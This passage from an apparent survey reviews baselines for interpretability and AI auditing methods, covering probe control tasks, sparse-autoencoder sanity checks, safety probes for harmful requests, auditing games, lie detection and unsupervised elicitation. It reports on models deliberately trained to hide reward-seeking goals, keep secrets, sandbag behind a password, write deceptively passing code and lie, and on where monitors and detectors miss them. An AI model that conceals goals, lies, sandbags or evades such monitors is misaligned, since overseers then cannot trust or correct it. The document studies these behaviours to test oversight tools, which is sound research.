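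*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control experiment for probes. Researchers had trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations, but a probe could do well just by memorising that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a second probe to predict those tags. No language model can have learned the random tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

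selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a small neural-network probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, so its selectivity is 5 points. A linear probe gets 96% and 71%, so its selectivity is 25 points. The linear probe's score is slightly lower but is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy at this task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell what the probe has used. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

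The random tags also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control, so the ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94% on the real task and 74% on the control. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Activations also record which word the model is reading, and a clear record makes memorising easier.

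A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

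### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. One version had the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, though one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a further control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so its input did not identify the token.

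They scored how easy 100 features per SAE were to describe. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to tell texts with the right tokens marked from texts with the wrong tokens marked. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with random inputs scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. Trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

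An untrained network can produce describable features because its input is already structured. One such feature was active on the word "papers", and the description duly said so. Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason. Suppose the input is in superposition, so that x = Dz for a sparse list of concepts z. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are new, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE can still find it. This argument covers only one multiplication, but experiments with small random networks suggest that the non-linear steps also preserve this structure and may even increase it. The SAE may therefore be describing the random network correctly. A random network is a weaker control than it sounds, because it removes the training but keeps much of the structure of language.

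The trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens that activated each feature. Features of the random networks were mostly active on only one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range, and some of these also had good descriptions. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They claim only that the usual average scores can't be used to show that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

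### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made part of the SAE random instead. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder computes its features from random directions. Training sets only the thresholds and the dictionary.
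- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random dictionary directions and may change them a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature, and guessing would score 0.50. For the editing score, researchers swap feature values between inputs to change one fact and leave others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at these two goals.

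| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Over all the layers, models and designs in their appendix, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The claim of a match relies on one baseline that scored 0.69 on probing and another that scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs on each test. Neither baseline did as well on the other test.

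The frozen decoder is also the wrong control for probing, because a probing classifier uses the feature values, which the encoder computes, and this baseline has a trained encoder. With the relevant control, the frozen encoder, the share lost is 38%. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, where the share lost is 27% and 20%. Random encoder directions therefore achieve most of the probing score, which is still a serious problem for anyone who cites such scores as evidence of learned features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 random features, a few will correlate with almost any concept, and the test uses labelled data to pick the best one.

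The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore still learn a lot, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10^−315 that any of its directions can point exactly at a given concept. The frozen decoder, which can't learn any directions, did much worse at editing. Even its random directions contained some information from the data, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

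Sometimes the metric is at fault. An edit that changes nothing fails on the chosen fact but leaves the others intact, so it scores about 0.5 for editing. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen baseline broke down completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score no better than guessing, but still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so editing scores at the layer tested are almost useless for judging an SAE's quality.

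Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two setups, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. This agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that many dictionary directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data. Each baseline took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.

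### Raw neurons

A simpler control leaves out the SAE and uses the individual numbers in the activation vector, often called neurons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared neurons with SAE features for concepts that a model uses while working out an answer.

One such concept is the carried 1 in addition. Adding the units in 17 + 25 produces a carry, but in 30 + 47 it does not. If a method has found the values inside the model that represent the carry, researchers can copy those values from the second sum into the first, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted result. The other two concepts, taken from multiple-choice science questions, are the right answer's position in the list and its letter.

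All but one of the methods below use the same procedure to choose what to swap, and that procedure learns from labelled examples. The exception is distributed alignment search (DAS), which needs no separate choice because it uses the labelled examples to learn new directions for each concept. Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. The scores are averages over layers.

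| Method | Gemma 2 2B: letter | Gemma 2 2B: position | Gemma 2 2B: carry | Llama 3.1 8B: letter | Llama 3.1 8B: position | Llama 3.1 8B: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 76 | 31 | 88 | 74 | 54 |
| Raw neurons | 82 | 63 | 33 | 85 | 69 | 47 |
| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 32 | 84 | 72 | 37 |
| SAE features | 70 | 54 | 32 | 74 | 55 | 38 |

SAE features scored 9 to 14 points lower than raw neurons in five of the six comparisons and about the same in the other. This is a stronger negative result than a tie with random features, because using the SAE lowered performance. However, the result applies only to precise control, and the benchmark does not score readability.

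When it had supervision, the elaborate method (DAS) did beat raw neurons in five of the six comparisons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the same benchmark, reports further substantial gains from methods with non-linear steps.

Mueller and colleagues also included a random control in a second test, for methods that look for a circuit, the set of connections that carries out a task. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the whole model's, so 0 was the best score. When GPT-2 had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the best methods did far better than random circuits, scoring 0.02 or 0.03 against 0.75. But on Llama 3.1 8B, one method, which selects connections by the similarity of their vectors, did worse than random circuits, scoring 0.83 against 0.74.

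### Detectors that use only the words

The linear probe, which SAE probes failed to beat at detecting harmful requests, also needs a control. Its score is supposed to depend on the model's activations, and a classifier that uses only the words of the request can test whether it does.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each probe learned to separate one set of malicious prompts from one set of harmless ones, and achieved above 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same sets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, got between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. (The bag-of-words classifier in AxBench came similarly close.) Even a probe on the first layer, before most of the model's computation, got 94% to 98%.

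Two detectors that both score near 100% may rely on different cues, so Wang and colleagues tested which cues the probes used. They had GPT-4o turn malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, for instance by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how malicious prompts are phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

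By contrast, the probes missed most unfamiliar malicious prompts. They caught at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and one probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, though. A probe can rank harmful prompts fairly well and still miss most of them if its threshold is wrong for the new data, as happened in Tsatsos's tests.

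These results may reflect the training data more than a flaw in probing itself. Each probe had learned from one source of malicious prompts and one source of harmless ones, so it could have separated them by differences in style. The DeepMind probe, which had learned from a deliberately varied mix, hardly got worse on new sources. Wang and colleagues also found that the models classified prompts correctly at least 96% of the time when asked whether they were safe. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. Asking the model directly is therefore another baseline for a probe, although it requires an extra run of the model.

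Wang and colleagues tested the word-counting classifier only on familiar data. Its score on unfamiliar data matters more, because that is where activations ought to help. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos's best probe beat a text-only classifier by at least 0.14 in AUROC. Activations can therefore improve on text alone, but measuring the improvement requires running a text-only control on the same test as the probe.

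### Descriptions of activations

Some newer methods translate a target model's activations into ordinary language by giving them to a second model, the verbaliser, which answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers contain any information that was not available from the target model's input text.

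Li and colleagues studied two methods that use a verbaliser, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into the verbaliser's computation, and needs no extra training when the verbaliser is a copy of the model being studied. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens and fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, without any activations.

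| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline matched LIT on one model and beat it on the other. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it could insert the activation at each layer in turn and was scored as correct if any of the answers was right.

The verbaliser might just be recovering the text from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. That copy also averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain LIT's score, though this doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text.

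In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge. When the verbaliser knew things that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge and so described the target incorrectly. This is more damaging than the tie, because the method failed on a question where the activations matter.

Li and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the benchmarks. If the input text and general knowledge are enough to answer a question, even a verbaliser that reads activations perfectly can't beat the text-only control. A fair test needs facts that the target model has learned but that are in neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge.

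## Tests with a hidden known answer: auditing, lie detection and elicitation

Researchers can create facts that only the target model has by training a model organism with a secret, or with a habit that it denies. Because the researchers know the answer and the investigator doesn't, they can score a prompt, a steering vector and an SAE alike by whether the investigator gets the answer right. Similarly, researchers can hide a benchmark's correct labels from a method and use them only to score its results.

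When there are no labelled examples to train a linear probe on, the simple baseline is usually to talk to the model. A black-box tool only sends text to the model and reads the replies, while a white-box tool needs the model's activations or weights.

### Auditing games and secrets

Sam Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in 2025. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the model they used. Marks and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it began to seek high reward-model scores more generally. They also trained it to hide this goal, so it gave made-up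 reasons for adding chocolate to recipes.

According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Such an audit can therefore work, but four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Later studies have used language models as auditors instead.

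Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- The Secret Side Constraint model follows an extra instruction encoded in base64, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
- The User Gender model answers questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

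The auditor was a smaller language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for and received one prompt, one reply and the output of a tool. The baseline was the same auditor without the tool's output.

The two best tools were black-box. A prefill starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model finish the sentence. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that its training in secrecy applies only when it speaks as the assistant. The white-box tools included SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted tokens. Many SAE features are active on almost any text, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

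score = average activation × log(1 / d),

where d is how often the feature is active in a large body of text.

Replies to ordinary questions already contained clues, and with these replies the white-box tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers ran the same tools on the original models, before the secret training. That output either didn't help or misled the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original Llama 3.3 70B could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came from the secret. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of SAE features.

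With direct questions about the secret, both black-box tools had success rates above 90% on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The white-box tools beat the baseline on both but succeeded less often than the black-box tools. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo model, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language made prefills more effective. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret internally, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

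### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared more tools on many more models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that only appears to solve a problem. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that show it or synthetic documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by plain fine-tuning on answers that don't reveal the behaviour or with KTO, a preference method that also penalises confessions. Using all four combinations of training for each behaviour produced 56 models.

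The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time using ordinary chat and usually one extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each of 13 tool set-ups.

Prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion (where the model continues raw text outside the chat format) each came in two versions. In the plain version, the agent wrote its own inputs. In the scaffolded version, a second model wrote varied inputs, and the agent received all the results. The investigator could read the most suspicious transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent.

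| Extra tool | Needs activations | Success rate over 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

The plain black-box tools gave no improvement over chat alone, so the whole gain came from the scaffolding. The tools failed to help partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it, and when it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

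The five white-box tools helped on some models and not on others. On models that had learned from documents and had plain fine-tuning against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On KTO models, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so over all 56 models the average white-box tool was about as good as no tool. Honesty steering lowers this average a lot, and the other four tools must have averaged about three points better than chat.

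Honesty steering was harmful because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The most useful white-box tools were steering with a vector derived from successful prefills, and activation oracles, a type of verbaliser. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15. The model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop the tools, so all these counts may be a little high.

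An agent can miss a behaviour even when its tool finds relevant evidence. On a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, the SAE tool correctly showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and didn't discover the hard-coding. A static test of the SAE might have counted these features as a success.

AuditBench doesn't isolate the effect of using activations, because the tools also differed in their inputs. The SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles analysed activations from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what it suspected. A white-box tool with equally good inputs might do better, but it should be compared with scaffolded prompting because plain chat is too weak a baseline.

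### Planted and natural behaviours

All these results come from behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to bring out in conversation than behaviours that arise by accident. AuditBench gives some reason to think so. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and been trained with plain fine-tuning not to confess them. When such a model continues raw text, it can reproduce something like those documents, which describe its behaviour explicitly. A model that develops an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training has probably never been trained on a description of it.

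The scaffolded tools gained much less on models that had learned from conversations. When those models also had KTO training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of twelve did worse than chat. A ranking based only on the first group of models would therefore greatly overstate how well black-box tools work on the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best approximates a future frontier model.

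Planting a secret in a model can also favour white-box tools. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated data. This biased activation patterns towards the secret, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, which removed much of the tools' advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The agent guessed the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did.

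They also cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The bias can therefore go either way, depending on whether training has left a description that the model can repeat or a trace in the activations that a tool can detect.

### Finding differences between two models

A developer with a new version of a model may want to know what has changed without having a particular change in mind. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to find out. Both take two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts and produce a list of hypotheses, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

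In the simple method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. In the other method, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads all the answers, and an SAE is applied to its activations rather than to those of the models being compared. The SAE shows which features are active more often on one set of answers than on the other. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses.

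Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had found that the SAE method discovered bigger differences than two language-model baselines, and at a lower cost. They scored a hypothesis by how much more often the behaviour appeared in one model's answers. Kempf and colleagues object that such a score mixes two things. They define frequency as the share of new prompts on which a judge sees the behaviour, and accuracy as the share of those on which the expected model shows it more strongly. The equivalent of the older score is then

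score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.1, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

The choice of measure affects which method wins. One test model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The simple method found that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", a hypothesis with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. The SAE method described its advice as counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against best practice, with a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%. The SAE hypothesis has the higher combined score, 0.16 to 0.034, largely because its wording covers more answers, but the simple method's description is clearer.

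Across three pairs of models, the simple method and the SAE method were about equally accurate. Their hypotheses had similar frequencies, and a panel of language models rated them about equally interesting. On two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the SAE method was more accurate, at 72.3% against 63.4%. Its hypotheses tended to concern details of the text. For example, it reported that the newer Gemini used more pipe and hyphen characters, while the simple method reported more tables. Only the simple method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, a difference that counting tokens would also have shown.

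None of Kempf and colleagues' five measures covers cost, so the results don't contradict Jiang and colleagues on that point. Both methods had also changed between the studies. The newer study grouped the differences in a new way and gave the SAE's reader model the user's prompt as well as the answer.

Neither method found the hidden assumption in Cywiński and colleagues' User Gender model. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and the original model. A method that reads only answers can't detect a behaviour that doesn't appear in them. White-box tools did help on this model in the original study, but the auditor there knew the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two options.

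### Honesty and lie detection

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to get a true answer from a model that knows it but says something else. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. In two of their five settings, an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives false answers under pressure, for example when a question suggests that the user wants to do harm. The other three use models trained to conceal something: the reward-seeking model from the 2025 auditing game, a model with secret instructions, and a "password-locked" model that does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password.

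No method could use labels from these settings, because in practice an honesty method would be most valuable when nobody can check the answers. But the methods could learn from examples in unrelated settings.

Plain fine-tuning worked best. The researchers wrote prompts that encourage deception and fine-tuned the models on honest answers to them. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they added a prompt asking for complete honesty. Any further training might make a model forget how to lie, so they also fine-tuned on code, ordinary instructions and web text as a control, and training on honest answers did clearly better. More elaborate versions, such as training a separate "honest-only" persona into the model, brought no clear further gain.

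To detect lies, the researchers quoted a conversation back to the model that had produced it and asked whether the assistant had said anything false. This simple baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.82. Their best method, which put the same question to a model trained for honesty and given an honesty prompt, reached 0.88. A steered model used as the classifier averaged 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

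Linear probes had beaten SAEs at spotting harmful requests, but they did badly at detecting lies, which they had to learn from unrelated examples. Apollo Research had trained a probe on pairs of conversations in which Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to be honest or dishonest, and it detected lies in role-play with an AUROC of 0.964. With the closest matching settings on Claude Haiku 3.5, the Anthropic team got 0.696. A search over layers and penalties, using only the last token, raised this to 0.816. Probes also generalised poorly to the auditing-game model.

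The researchers tuned some methods more than others, though. They stopped developing probes after the first poor results, and made their honesty steering vector from a single pair of conversations. They warn that the losing methods might do better with more development, and say that probes and steering have already been useful in audits of frontier models.

Two methods that use activations did win in particular settings. Adding random noise to the activations worked extremely well on the password-locked model, although it generally didn't improve honesty elsewhere. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the team found an SAE feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" that detected every lie in the setting with harmful questions. No other method did as well there. The comparison slightly favours the feature, because it suits one setting, while the prompts had to be the same in all five. Someone who knew the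 questions were multiple-choice could have written a better prompt too.

An even cheaper baseline is to ask more than once. If an auditor can check a confession after getting one, a single honest answer among several is enough. The measure for this is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where c of n sampled answers are honest, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the result is averaged over questions. On the auditing-game model, prompting had an honesty rate of 10% and honesty fine-tuning 36%. If every question had the same 10% chance of an honest answer, four tries would include at least one 34% of the time. The measured results were similar: four answers from a prompted model were about as useful as one from the best honesty method. In every setting except the one with secret instructions, four tries with the best prompt beat one try with the fine-tuned model.

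Later studies have raised doubts about both the detectors and the tests. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-weight models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat prompted baselines, and a larger model with only a prompt often did better. A larger model may therefore be a better use of a lie-detection budget than specialised training.

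The models trained for these tests may not be lying, because they may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to hold. A model that has learned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or it may repeat it as a reflex. A post about *Did you lie?* describes a survey of seven families of trained models. For most of them, the survey finds only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The study itself, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that this makes earlier detection results, whether positive or negative, hard to interpret. Some methods may have lost because the models lacked the beliefs the methods were meant to detect.

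Anthropic's team had looked for evidence of this kind, for instance by checking that Claude gave the correct answer when nobody mentioned harm. They were less sure about the auditing-game model, where the hidden fact concerned its own goals, and about the password-locked model, which gives wrong answers in almost every context. Most of the trained models had learned to lie but not to defend a lie when someone quoted it back to them. The simple question would be a much weaker baseline against a model that lied consistently.

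### Elicitation without labels

A base model, which has had no chat training, may be able to tell a correct solution from a wrong one but not do so when asked. Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out such abilities without using correct labels. To test a method, researchers hide a benchmark's correct ("golden") labels from it, then compare its results with those of training on the golden labels.

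Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that make sense together, as measured by

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the label that ICM gives it, P is the base model's probability and α is a weight. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. On its own it would favour giving every example the same label, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct. There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up in steps:

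1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and has the model label it, with the labelled examples in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it chooses the consistent pair of labels with the highest U.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases over time, so later mistakes are less likely to get in.

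ICM matched training on golden labels at checking school mathematics (GSM8K) and spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). It beat training on human labels at judging which of two chatbot answers was better (Alpaca). It was 80% accurate at guessing an author's gender from blog posts, compared with 60% for people. Anthropic also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety but worse ones on mathematics and code.

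The main baselines without task labels were zero-shot prompts, which give the model no examples. One went to the base model and was often no better than guessing, and the other went to a commercial chat model. A few examples might help a base model simply by showing what the task is, even if their labels are wrong. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt. They measured the headroom closed with zero-shot accuracy as the baseline, which is the share of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels that the examples closed.

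Random labels alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the data set. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of prompts with golden labels. On GSM8K, prompts with random labels reached about 61% accuracy, compared with about 68% for golden labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues then added two parts of ICM without its search. The first, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next. The second, a consistency rule, removes contradictory labels between rounds. Together, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning. Choosing only the most confident predictions added little. Most of ICM's benefit on these data sets could therefore come from a few rounds of ordinary prompting, although bootstrapping may indirectly favour labels that predict each other, which ICM is designed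 to do.

Another weakness of the original baseline was a stray space at the end of the prompt. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends in a space makes a number more likely to come next than a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with zero-shot prompting and 78% with golden labels, compared with about 65% and 80% in the ICM paper. The gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels, which is what a method could hope to close, was therefore about 3 points instead of 15, though they aren't sure how much of the change was due to the prompt.

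ICM also takes a lot of compute. Each step runs the model once for every example labelled so far, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The comparison with ICM is less firm than the one with golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's scores from its paper because they couldn't reproduce them with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete. They confirmed with the ICM team that their settings were correct, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping early would have given a better score, but a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

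On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule may have helped both methods unfairly. The rule gives two answers to the same question the same label whenever their correct labels agree, so it leaks information about the hidden correct labels. A model that correctly classifies one answer as false may then be able to label several others without evaluating them separately.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy from training on golden labels rose by about 10 points. Most of the simple methods didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing. They didn't test ICM at this size. With a large set of correct labels, the model probably learns something new, which it can't do through elicitation.

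Neither approach has a way to choose the right concept when another is more salient to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this by testing ICM on pairs of poems, where the hidden rule was that a poem mentioning the sun was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. A false belief that is common in human writing would be more worrying, since labels based on it could be perfectly consistent.

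Earlier benchmarks for unsupervised elicitation avoided three realistic challenges. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, a correct answer to every question, and no rival concept more prominent than the truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder data sets that included these challenges. They tested existing methods, combinations of several unsupervised predictors, and unsupervised methods combined with training on easier labelled problems. Some new combinations occasionally beat the existing methods, but no technique did well reliably.

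## What laboratories use in deployed systems

A company that monitors its chatbot for misuse has to check every request at an acceptable cost and without a noticeable delay, while users keep sending inputs unlike the monitor's training data. Few benchmarks impose all of these constraints, so a company's choice of method can offer evidence that benchmarks don't. But companies also choose methods for reasons other than accuracy, such as compatibility with existing systems, and they rarely publish full comparisons. For example, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built production monitors around probes, but their papers on them don't test SAE probes, so they don't show whether SAEs would have done worse.

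### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. The long test prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

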